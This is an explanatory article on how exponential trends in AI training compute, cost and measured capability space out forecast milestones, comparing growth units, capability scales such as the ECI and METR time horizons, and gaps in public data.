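# When exponential trends in AI compute, cost and capability produce evenly spaced milestones

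## How exponential growth spaces its milestones

Exponential growth is growth by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that triples every year adds more each year than it did the year before. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and so does a colony of bacteria until its food runs low. Since about 2010, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have increased training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they use to train a model, roughly exponentially. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling along a similar path. Forecasters rely on these trends, often to estimate when AI will reach milestones such as a training run ten, a hundred or a thousand times the size of today's largest.

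If growth is exponential, milestones that are each the same multiple of the last arrive at equal intervals. Growing from 10 to 100 takes as long as growing from 1 to 10, even though the increase is ten times as large. This rule is easy to misapply because it requires both a constant growth rate and a constant ratio between milestones. Exponential growth can also be slow. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 116 years to become ten times bigger, and another 116 to become ten times bigger again.

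The annual growth factor, *g*, is the number by which a quantity is multiplied over one year. With *g* = 4.5, a quantity is 4.5 times as large after one year and about 20 times as large after two, since 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Doubling 4.5 to get 9 is a common mistake. The equivalent monthly growth factor is the twelfth root of 4.5, or about 1.13.

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time, meaning it always takes the same amount of time to double. The National Science Teaching Association's *Exponential growth and doubling time* explains exponential growth to school readers this way. If a city takes 10 years to go from 100,000 to 200,000 people and keeps growing exponentially, it reaches 400,000 ten years after that.

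An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. For timing a trend, only the ratio between two levels matters. Textbooks also use the term to label a single number. Lumen Learning's *Exponential and Logarithmic Models* assigns the distance to the nearest star, about 40 trillion kilometres, the order of magnitude 10^13. That usage doesn't help with timing, because it gives 9.9 and 10.1 different orders of magnitude though they are almost equal. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Exponential and Logarithmic Models*, 10 bacteria that double every hour become 10,240 after ten hours. Ten doublings are therefore a factor of 1,024, or very nearly three orders of magnitude.

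### The spacing formula

Start with a quantity at level *x₀* today. After *t* years of exponential growth it stands at

x(t) = x₀ × g^t

Now pick a milestone *M* and ask when the quantity gets there. That means solving x₀ × g^t = M for *t*, and the tool for the job is the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition and powers into multiplication. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides and rearranging gives

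t = ln(M / x₀) / ln g

The next milestone is *b* times higher, at *bM*. The same steps put its date at ln(bM / x₀) / ln g, and because ln(bM / x₀) equals ln b + ln(M / x₀), subtracting the first date from the second leaves

gap = ln b / ln g years

Both *x₀* and *M* cancel, so the gap depends only on the ratio between successive milestones and on the growth rate. It is the same from 1 to 10 as from a billion to ten billion.

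The starting level still matters for the dates. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that *g* is 4.5 but overestimates today's level by a factor of two. Every milestone will then come one doubling time, about five and a half months, later than forecast. Because the delay is the same for all of them, the forecast spacing will still be right. An error in *g* is worse because it makes every forecast gap too long or too short, and these errors add up from one milestone to the next.

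The choice of *b* changes the length of the gaps between milestones but leaves them equal. Milestones a factor of 2 apart are ln 2 / ln *g* years apart, and milestones a factor of 10 apart are ln 10 / ln *g* years apart. The ratio of these gaps doesn't depend on *g*, so a tenfold increase always takes ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.32, times as long as a doubling. Powers of seven would be evenly spaced too. The numbers 10, 100 and 1,000 look like natural milestones only because people count in tens.

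| Annual growth factor *g* | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) | Tenfold time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| 3.3 | 0.52 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| 4.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 13 | 1.11 | 3.2 | 10.8 |

These rates are realistic. In *Data on AI Models*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and September 2025, which is close to the 4.5 row. The bottom row matches a finding by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling 13-fold a year. The formula also works for falling prices, since a 13-fold fall in price is a 13-fold rise in performance per dollar. Roodman and Bye also give the rate as a fall of 47% a quarter, which agrees with the yearly figure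 because four such quarters leave 0.53^4, or about 8%, of the original price, roughly one thirteenth.

In the row for *g* = 10, the tenfold time is exactly one year, so the trend passes one power of ten per calendar year. This rate has no special significance; the time comes to one year because *g* and the factor between milestones are both 10, so the two logarithms in the formula cancel. At *g* = 13 the powers of ten are just as evenly spaced, but they come every 10.8 months, so their dates drift backwards through the calendar year. At the square root of 10, about 3.16, they come every two years.

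On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. An exponentially growing quantity plotted on this axis against time forms a straight line, so it crosses evenly spaced marks at evenly spaced times. The slope of the line is the growth rate, so the plot can also be used to measure growth. In *Exponential growth*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, the natural logarithm of a cumulative count of disease cases follows a straight line rising 0.251 a day, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.251, or 2.76 days.

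### Milestones a fixed amount apart

The formula covers equal-ratio milestones, each a fixed multiple of the last. Exponential growth does not evenly space equal-step milestones, each a fixed amount above the last, such as one million users, then two million, then three. Many of the milestones people watch for are of this kind.

With *g* = 10 again, going from 1 to 2 is a doubling and takes 3.6 months. Going from 2 to 3 is an increase of only half and takes 2.1 months, and going from 3 to 4 takes 1.5 months. The steps keep getting shorter, and the one from 9 to 10 takes about 17 days. Together the nine steps take twelve months, the time needed for tenfold growth. Once the quantity reaches 100, the next unit takes about a day and a half. Someone counting units would see rapid acceleration even though the growth rate had not changed.

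Scientific American's *What Is Benford's Law?* explains that growing from 1,000 to 2,000 requires a doubling, while growing from 8,000 to 9,000 requires only a 12.5% increase. The same pattern repeats at each power of ten. This is one reason so many real-world numbers begin with a 1 (about 30% in data that follow Benford's law). The *g* = 10 trend likewise spends 30% of its year, or 3.6 months, between 1 and 2. The leading digit of an exponential trend therefore changes slowly just after each power of ten and quickly just before the next.

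The round-number sequence 1, 2, 5, 10 has nearly equal ratios, with steps that multiply by 2, 2.5 and 2. At *g* = 10 these steps take 3.6, 4.8 and 3.6 months. A forecaster who expected even spacing could mistake the middle gap, which is about a third longer, for a slowdown, although the difference comes entirely from the choice of round numbers. Dividing each gap by the logarithm of its ratio makes the gaps comparable.

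Under linear growth, which adds the same amount in every period, equal-step milestones are the evenly spaced ones, and equal-ratio milestones quickly get farther apart. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 9 units a year reaches 10 after one year, 100 after another ten years, and 1,000 after another hundred, so each tenfold increase takes ten times as long as the one before.

### When the growth rate moves

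So far we have assumed a constant *g*. Real trends speed up and slow down, and small changes in the doubling time have surprisingly large effects on the milestones.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is a geometric series, and it adds up to

40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

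As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months without reaching it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, and the trend passes any finite level before then. In general, the limit is the first doubling time divided by the fractional reduction in each successive doubling time, here 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

The rule comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding work of the best engineers at a leading AI company. It extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a given success rate (80% in this forecast). In one version of the model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 4.5 months. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a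 computational physicist, derived the formula above for that version. It pointed out that with those numbers the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and that the formula gives a complex number for 2030, which is meaningless as a length of task.

The critic also observed that a forecast built on this curve barely responds to how capable AI is today, which is odd for such a forecast. Under a constant doubling time, a lower start delays every milestone by the same amount. Lifland and Jurkovic began at a time horizon of 15 minutes. Starting at 15 nanoseconds would add about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. If each doubling is instead 10% shorter than the last, all 36 fit into the first 44 months, and the curve still reaches infinity on the same date. The critic allowed that the curve might serve as an approximation over a short stretch, and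 the model does switch to a different method once the horizon passes a threshold. It is disputed whether AI progress has been superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking, and this arithmetic cannot resolve the dispute.

A shrinking doubling time does not always make a trend reach infinity by a finite date. "Superexponential" describes a family of curves, as the critic says, and they behave very differently. If successive doublings took 4 months, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total time would grow without limit, so the trend would not reach infinity by any finite date. It would if each doubling took a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

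Lifland and Jurkovic also gave some weight to the opposite case, in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. The table compares these possibilities with a constant doubling time and with linear growth. In the first three rows, the first doubling takes 4 months. The linear row takes as long as the constant-doubling row to reach its first tenfold increase.

| Kind of growth | 1 to 10 (months) | 10 to 100 (months) | 100 to 1,000 (months) |
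|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 11.8 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Constant doubling time | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 14.9 | 20.4 | 28.1 |
| Linear | 13.3 | 133 | 1,329 |

In the first column, the top three rows differ by about three months, which could be lost in noisy data. By the third column, one gap is nearly five times another. A single tenfold change is therefore weak evidence about which kind of growth is under way, and two or three in a row are much better evidence.

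Growth can also slow as a quantity nears a ceiling. For example, a quantity on a logistic curve might grow tenfold a year while it is small but never exceed 150. It would go from 1 to 10 in 12.3 months, close to the 12 months that exponential growth would take. Going from 10 to 100 would take 17.4 months, and it would never reach 1,000.

### Which unit to use for a growth rate

The annual factor, the doubling time and the OOMs per year in the first table all describe the same rate. They differ in how easy they are to calculate with and how easy they are to misinterpret.

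Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI has argued for measuring growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. In a September 2023 post in the running thread *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes*, Sevilla (2021) called doubling times "a terrible metric", mainly because they are hard to combine. Training compute, for example, equals the money spent on a training run multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Suppose that spending doubles every 0.6 years and compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Finding the doubling time of training compute then takes a calculation that few people can do in their heads. The two doubling times have to be converted to doublings per year (1.67 and 0.40) and added (2.07), and the reciprocal of that sum gives a doubling time of 0.48 years, or 5.8 months.

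Growth rates expressed in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year can be added. Spending grows by 0.50 OOMs a year and compute per dollar by 0.12, so training compute grows by 0.62 OOMs a year, and a tenfold increase takes 1 / 0.62 = 1.6 years.

| Unit | Spending | Compute per dollar | Training compute | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (years) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.48 | Invert, add, invert back |
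| Doublings per year | 1.67 | 0.40 | 2.07 | Add |
| OOMs per year | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 | Add |
| Annual growth factor | 3.17 | 1.32 | 4.19 | Multiply |
| Percentage growth | 217% | 32% | 319% | Convert to factors, multiply, convert back |

Addition also shows how much each part contributes. If spending stopped growing, only the 0.12 would remain, and the next tenfold increase would take more than 8 years instead of 1.6.

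Sevilla gives a second example, which contains a small error. Hardware improves by 0.4 OOMs a year, investment grows by 0.1 and algorithms improve by 0.5, so effective compute (compute after crediting better algorithms) grows by 1.0 OOM a year and takes 5 years to go from 10^25 operations to 10^30. Sevilla then says that if investment stopped growing, the pace would halve and the gap would take 10 years. But adding the remaining rates gives 0.9 OOMs a year, so the gap would take about 5.6 years. The pace would halve if algorithms stopped improving instead.

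Shortcuts for working with percentages fail at AI's growth rates. Small rates can be added with little error, so 3% and 2% make about 5%, and dividing 70 by the percentage gives a decent doubling time. But adding 217% and 32% gives 249%, when the combined increase is 319%. For growth of 350% a year (*g* = 4.5), the rule of 70 gives a doubling time of 2.4 months, when the right answer is 5.5. Sevilla had also met people who took a 200% increase to mean a doubling, when it means a tripling.

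The other complaint about doubling times is that they distort uncertainty. Sevilla recalled a case at Epoch AI in which the estimated doubling times ran from days to years and looked impossible. The data were noisy, and expressing the estimates as doubling times exaggerated the spread. Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so if the growth rate might be close to zero, the doubling time might be enormous. For example, an estimate of 0.30 ± 0.25 OOMs a year gives a doubling time of about one year. The range around that growth rate is symmetric, but the corresponding range of doubling times is very lopsided, from 0.55 to 6 years.

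Commenters in the thread disagreed about what should replace doubling times. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the case against them but mildly preferred doublings per year. Christiano thought the arithmetic was easier, that it helped that English has a word for a doubling but not for a tenfold rise, and that whole doublings are simpler to talk about than fractions of an OOM. Another commenter, Gavin, wanted the annual factor, with the factor per decade beside it, because very few people will read "0.1 OOMs" correctly. Sevilla agreed that the public would understand the annual factor better and said that Epoch AI's dashboard already used it by default, though it still had the drawback of requiring people to multiply in their heads.

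Gavin's objection seems right for headlines and Sevilla's argument seems right for calculations, and a forecaster can calculate in one unit and publish in another. The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard lists the growth of frontier training compute as 5 times a year, as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 OOMs a year. It also lists growth of 3.5 times a year in training costs and 1.49 times a year in chip performance per dollar, so we can redo Sevilla's sum with current figures. In OOMs these are 0.54 and 0.17, which add up to 0.71, almost exactly the dashboard's rate for compute. The match is partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023 and the compute figure goes back to 2020.

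## Choosing a measure on which equal steps mean something

The spacing formula needs a level and a growth factor, and both depend on the scale, so a forecaster has to choose a measure before fitting a curve. Two well-known charts of AI progress show how much this choice matters. One plots the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmark tests. The best score has risen along a roughly straight line since 2023, although Epoch AI finds that the line became almost twice as steep in April 2024. The other chart plots the 50% time horizon, which the research group METR estimates as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. It has risen exponentially. The two charts cover much the same models and years, but the first shows steady gains, while the second shows each year's gain as much larger than the last.

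### Ratios need a true zero

Training operations, dollars and hours are measured on ratio scales. Zero means none of the quantity, so the ratio between two amounts is the same in any unit. A training run of 10^26 operations is ten times as large as a run of 10^25, whether we count single operations or trillions of them.

Celsius is an interval scale. Equal steps are equal amounts of warming, but ratios mean nothing because the zero is a convention. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees doubles the Celsius number but raises the Fahrenheit number by 36%, from 50 to 68. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only the order, not the size of the gaps.

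The ECI is at best an interval scale, so percentage differences between its scores aren't meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index describes the scale as arbitrary. Epoch AI stretched and shifted its raw scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) sits at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) sits at 150, which is 15% higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gave the same two models about 1.8 and 2.6, which puts GPT-5 about 44% higher.

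A model "ten times more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 1,300 on today's scale. On the older scale it would score about 18, which converts to roughly 540 on today's. The phrase therefore has no fixed meaning on an index. A forecaster can still ask when the best score will reach 160, 170 and 180, because those steps are equal and linear growth would reach them at equal intervals.

A score of 20% on a test means twice as many right answers as 10%, but not necessarily twice the ability, because the answers are only a sample of that ability and scores have a floor and a ceiling. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test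 of common sense.

The floor is often above zero and the ceiling below 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, and mistakes in the answer key lower even a perfect model's score by a few points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both in an index built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by the best attainable score minus the guessing rate. On a four-option test with a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. The correction moves the ends of the scale to 0 and 100, but models' scores still bunch up near them.

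### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sizes its steps

The ECI is an attempt to get past the floors and ceilings by joining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one long scale. It borrows its method from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope, *α*, sets how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when z is 0, so a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

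A model with an ECI of 150 has different expected scores on two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, if their slopes differ. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it is σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%. The steeper benchmark better distinguishes models of similar ability, but its scores approach 100% at a lower ECI. A model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML.

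The formula also shows how a benchmark's maximum score can hide steady progress. Suppose models improve by 10 ECI points a year, starting at the difficulty of ARC-AGI. Their scores on it rise from 50% to 89%, then 98.5%, then 99.8%. The yearly gains shrink from 39 percentage points to about 10, then about 1, so someone watching only that benchmark would conclude that progress had stalled.

Epoch AI observes only the scores, and estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The 2025 paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. (Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index gives the current number of benchmarks as 41.) The fit is still possible because different tests have models in common. If enough models took both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two tests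 are in difficulty, and a model that took only the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as one that took only the easy test. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume the fairly straight line that appears when capability is plotted over time.

The size of a step is another matter, because the assumed curve sets it. Solving the formula for capability gives

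C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

On ARC-AGI, a score of 72% corresponds to an ECI of 149.9, 90% to 155.9 and 99% to 167.3. Going from 72% to 90% therefore adds 6 ECI points, and going from 90% to 99%, which is half as many percentage points, adds more than 11. If we assumed instead that scores rise linearly with capability between 0% and 100%, the second gain in capability would be half the first.

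Ho and colleagues tried that straight-line version on the whole dataset, and it fitted as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%. So the data don't show which curve is right, or therefore how large a step is. The choice matters less in practice because Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where the two curves differ least, and because a model's index draws on all its benchmarks. They also refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 capability units a year on the old scale, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. The overall trend is therefore fairly secure, but the exact size of the gap between two particular models is much less certain.

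According to Epoch AI, a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, and a change in the trend's slope should mean faster or slower progress. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a 10-point gain corresponds to a horizon four times as long, and a gain of about 17 points to one ten times as long, so equal steps on the ECI match equal ratios in hours.

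The "equally impressive" part is hard to reconcile with how people reacted to actual models. When Ho and colleagues extended the index back to GPT-3, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came to about 0.6 units and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to about 1, yet many people had felt that the first jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the second jump feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models rest on too little data. The index may also not measure impressiveness.

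### The case against any scale of capability

In August 2026 a sceptic argued that AI capability has no good y-axis. For a chart's steps to mean something, a test score has to track the skill that the test samples, and that skill has to track what people mean by capability. Even if both relationships are only rough, a higher score is decent evidence of a better model, but the gap between two scores doesn't show how much better it is. A pupil who gets 80% in a French exam does not know twice as much French as a classmate who gets 40%.

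On this view the steady ECI and the soaring time horizon are nearly the same data. METR times people on a suite of tasks, runs models on the same tasks and then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's horizon. This is the ECI formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. Plotted against time, the plain percentage of tasks that each model completes looks much like the ECI. The trend becomes exponential only when the scores are converted to hours, with every 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon. A model that moved from 40% to 70% would gain about five doublings, which would make its horizon about 32 times as long.

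METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the 426 minutes gained in that one update would exceed all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was about 1.3, compared with about nine between GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, whose horizon was around 30 seconds, and Opus 4.5. At six percentage points per doubling, the update corresponds to a gain of about 8 points on the suite.

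These particular numbers are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and few were left to set an upper bound on its ability. If the low end is correct, the update gained 7 minutes. On the stricter horizon, which requires an 80% success rate, the gain was only about 40% of everything that came before.

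The example does not depend on exact numbers, though, because any quantity that grows exponentially adds as much in its latest doubling as in all its previous history. This is also true of training compute, and nobody rejects operations as a unit because of it. The sceptic's objection applies only to the further claim that hours measure *capability*. People already have rough intuitions about capability, and few would call one version update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

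The mismatch may arise from how long people take over tasks. The sceptic proposes that the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task relative to that person's ability. Studies of human test-takers fit this fairly well. Their completion times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and an abler person is faster by a roughly constant multiple. METR's own engineers, for example, were about ten times as fast as outside experts on tasks taken from METR's code. If this is right, a model that improves by equal steps will complete tasks that take people exponentially longer, and the exponential trend reflects human working time as much as AI progress.

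If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long. Like any error in the starting level, that would change the dates of milestones but not the gaps between them.

### Why hours may still be the right unit

The best argument for measuring capability in hours, which the sceptic also makes, is that employers buy work by the hour, so "can do tasks twice as long" is a reasonable stand-in for "can do twice as much useful work". Someone who wants to know when AI could take on a month-long project needs a measure in units of time, and an ECI of 170 would first have to be converted. The distortion may also lie in our intuitions rather than in the hours scale. Human senses respond roughly logarithmically to brightness and loudness, and people may likewise perceive a tenfold gain in ability as a modest step.

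Sceptics answer that the link between horizon and economic value looks loose. Over 2025 and 2026, the horizon rose from about one hour to about five. METR's estimates of how much AI tools speed up software engineers rose only from about −20% to about +20%, and the later figure came with many caveats. A model that completes self-contained eight-hour tasks half the time cannot necessarily do a day's work, which involves other people, changing goals and results that are hard to check.

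Agreement between measures is also some evidence in their favour. Ho and colleagues used the index to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, and it accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so averaging many tests evidently captures something general. The result doesn't show that this general quantity grows in a straight line, since two scales can agree closely and both be distorted. The sceptic suspects such a distortion in the 2024 change of slope, which appeared on both scales and may come from newer tests that separate models more finely.

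Forecasters can make checkable predictions without settling what capability really is. For example, they can predict when AI will reach a particular time horizon, in hours, on a named suite of tasks. A prediction that AI will be ten times more capable by 2028 can't be checked, because it doesn't specify how capability is measured.

### Prediction error as a rival measure

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text during pretraining, the first stage of building the model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it as a shared measure, called log-perplexity. On OpenAI's main test data, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and was about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

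Pachocki concedes that the floor, the lowest error any model could reach, is unknown. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would have removed a quarter. Calculating the ratio between two levels of avoidable error therefore requires knowing the floor. Pachocki also expects smaller drops in error to mean larger gains in intelligence as models near the floor, so equal drops would not represent equal gains in intelligence either.

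The loss also misses everything a model learns after pretraining, notably in reinforcement learning, which trains it by rewarding good answers. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that Kaplan's figures show almost identical losses for three successive Claude Sonnet models, though they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower index score (137 against 149). So loss can rank models in the wrong order when their later training differs.

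| Measure | Does zero mean none? | Do equal steps mean the same? | Milestones that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | Yes | Yes | Tenfold increases |
| Price of a fixed performance (dollars) | Yes | Yes | Tenfold falls |
| Time horizon (hours) | Yes | Yes for working time, disputed for capability | Doublings, or a named length such as a month |
| Benchmark score (%) | Yes for answers, no for ability | No, especially near 0% and 100% | A named score on a named test |
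| ECI (points) | No | Only if the assumed curve is right | Equal numbers of points |
| Pretraining loss | The floor is unknown | No | A named loss on named data |

### Gaps in the public record

Even a well-chosen measure is useless if too few models have been scored on it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit covered 62 systems as of 12 August 2026, of which 27 had private weights (learned parameters) and 35 had downloadable weights. It also recorded 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections, with a source for each.

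Of the audit's 62 systems, 43 have compute estimates and 26 have METR horizons, but only seven have both. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate but no horizon. All the horizons belong to closed systems, most of which have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. A curve linking compute to time horizon would therefore rest on seven closed models, none released in 2026. Costa picked the systems by hand, so these proportions describe only that sample, but a wider sample would still lack the compute figures that closed developers do not publish.

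Changing the test can also change the measured growth rate. METR has replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, and seven systems have a figure on both. Costa compared the two sets of figures on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left growth rates unchanged. At 1.206, one doubling on the old version becomes about 1.2 on the new one, and a tenfold rise becomes 16-fold. The doubling time shrinks by about 17% with no change in the models, so a forecaster who joined old figures to new ones without converting them could mistake the switch for a speed-up. The interval only just excludes 1, and seven systems is a small sample. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

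MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is its harder successor. Whether the newer test stretches the scale again depends on the curve we assume. For six systems that took both, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores is 0.976 if we convert the scores with the logistic curve that the ECI uses, 1.312 on plain percentages, and 1.984 on the logarithms of the percentages. Results from six systems don't show which scale is right.

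The record also depends heavily on METR's time horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements (73%). Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so any error in the tasks probably affects all of them.

### A checklist

Costa ends with a list of what a forecast should report. The checklist below draws on it and adds the questions about scale.

1. Write down the decision or question first, and use the unit in which someone will act on the answer. A question about budgets needs dollars, and one about delegating work needs hours.
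2. Check what zero means. If it is a convention or its position is unknown, don't write "ten times" and don't use the spacing formula for equal-ratio milestones.
3. For a percentage score, look at where the latest models stand. If most are below 10% or above 90%, find a harder or easier test.
4. If the scale rests on an assumed curve, refit the data with another plausible one. Drop any conclusion that disappears.
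5. Name the exact version of the test, and the tools and computing budget that each model had. When the version changes, convert the old figures using systems that took both.
6. If the forecast uses one quantity to predict another, count the systems that have both, and ask why the others lack one.
7. Count how many independent groups produced the measurements. Fifty results from one group are not fifty replications.
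8. Before publishing, say what result on which test would count as reaching the milestone, and how to score the forecast if the test changes in the meantime.

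## Estimating the growth rate of training compute

The spacing formula suits training compute because zero means no operations and equal differences represent equal amounts of computation, so we only need to find the growth rate *g*. We start with a list of models that gives each one's release date and number of training operations, then calculate the spacing between milestones in four steps.

1. Decide which models count: only those that set a record, the five or ten largest at the time of release, or every notable model.
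2. Choose where the period starts and ends.
3. Take the base-10 logarithm of each compute figure and fit a straight line to the logarithms against the dates. The slope, *s*, is the growth in OOMs per year.
4. Convert the slope. The annual growth factor is 10^s, and a tenfold increase takes 12 / *s* months.

Here are five language models, each at or near the record when its developer released it.

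| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (Google) | October 2019 | 4 × 10^22 | 22.6 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 23.5 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (outside estimate) | 26.7 |

Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The line's slope is one sum over the five models divided by another. The numerator (14.4) is the sum of each model's difference from the average date (2022.24) multiplied by its difference from the average logarithm (24.5). The denominator (20.9) is the sum of the squared date differences. The slope is 0.69 OOMs a year, which means training compute multiplies by 4.9 each year and by ten every 17.4 months.

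Small changes to the list move that answer quite a lot.

| Change to the list | Annual growth factor | Tenfold time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 17.4 |
| Start with GPT-3 instead of T5 | 4.4 | 18.7 |
| Stop at GPT-4 | 5.2 | 16.8 |
| Halve the estimate for Grok 4 | 4.4 | 18.7 |
| Add AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 3.3 | 23.3 |

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which took far more compute than any language model of its day. Including it puts a very high point at the start of the trend line, which lowers the estimated growth rate from 5.2 to 3.3 times a year. Over five years, training compute would grow about 3,800-fold at the higher rate and about 390-fold at the lower one.

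### Which models and which operations

Record-setting models are few, so one outlier like AlphaGo Zero can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Including the largest few models at each date gives more data points and a more stable trend line. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released, so the compute needed to qualify rises as models grow.

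Epoch AI also keeps a list of "large-scale" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^23 operations. The list is useful for counting models, but fitting a line to it would give too low a growth rate because the threshold is fixed. In 2017 hardly anything except AlphaGo Zero qualified, while by 2025 a routine commercial model did. The early years would include only the outliers and the later years nearly every model, so the average would seem to have risen less than it really did.

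The widest option is to include every notable model. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically important or the best at something when released. Many of these models come from small teams, so the result describes the field more than its leaders. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for this group grew by a factor of 4.4 a year from 2010 to September 2025. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2025 AI Index gives a doubling time of about five months for notable models, or a factor of 5.3 a year. Some of the difference may be due to rounding, because a factor of 4.4 a year means a doubling every 5.6 months, and rounding that down to five months raises the annual factor to 5.3.

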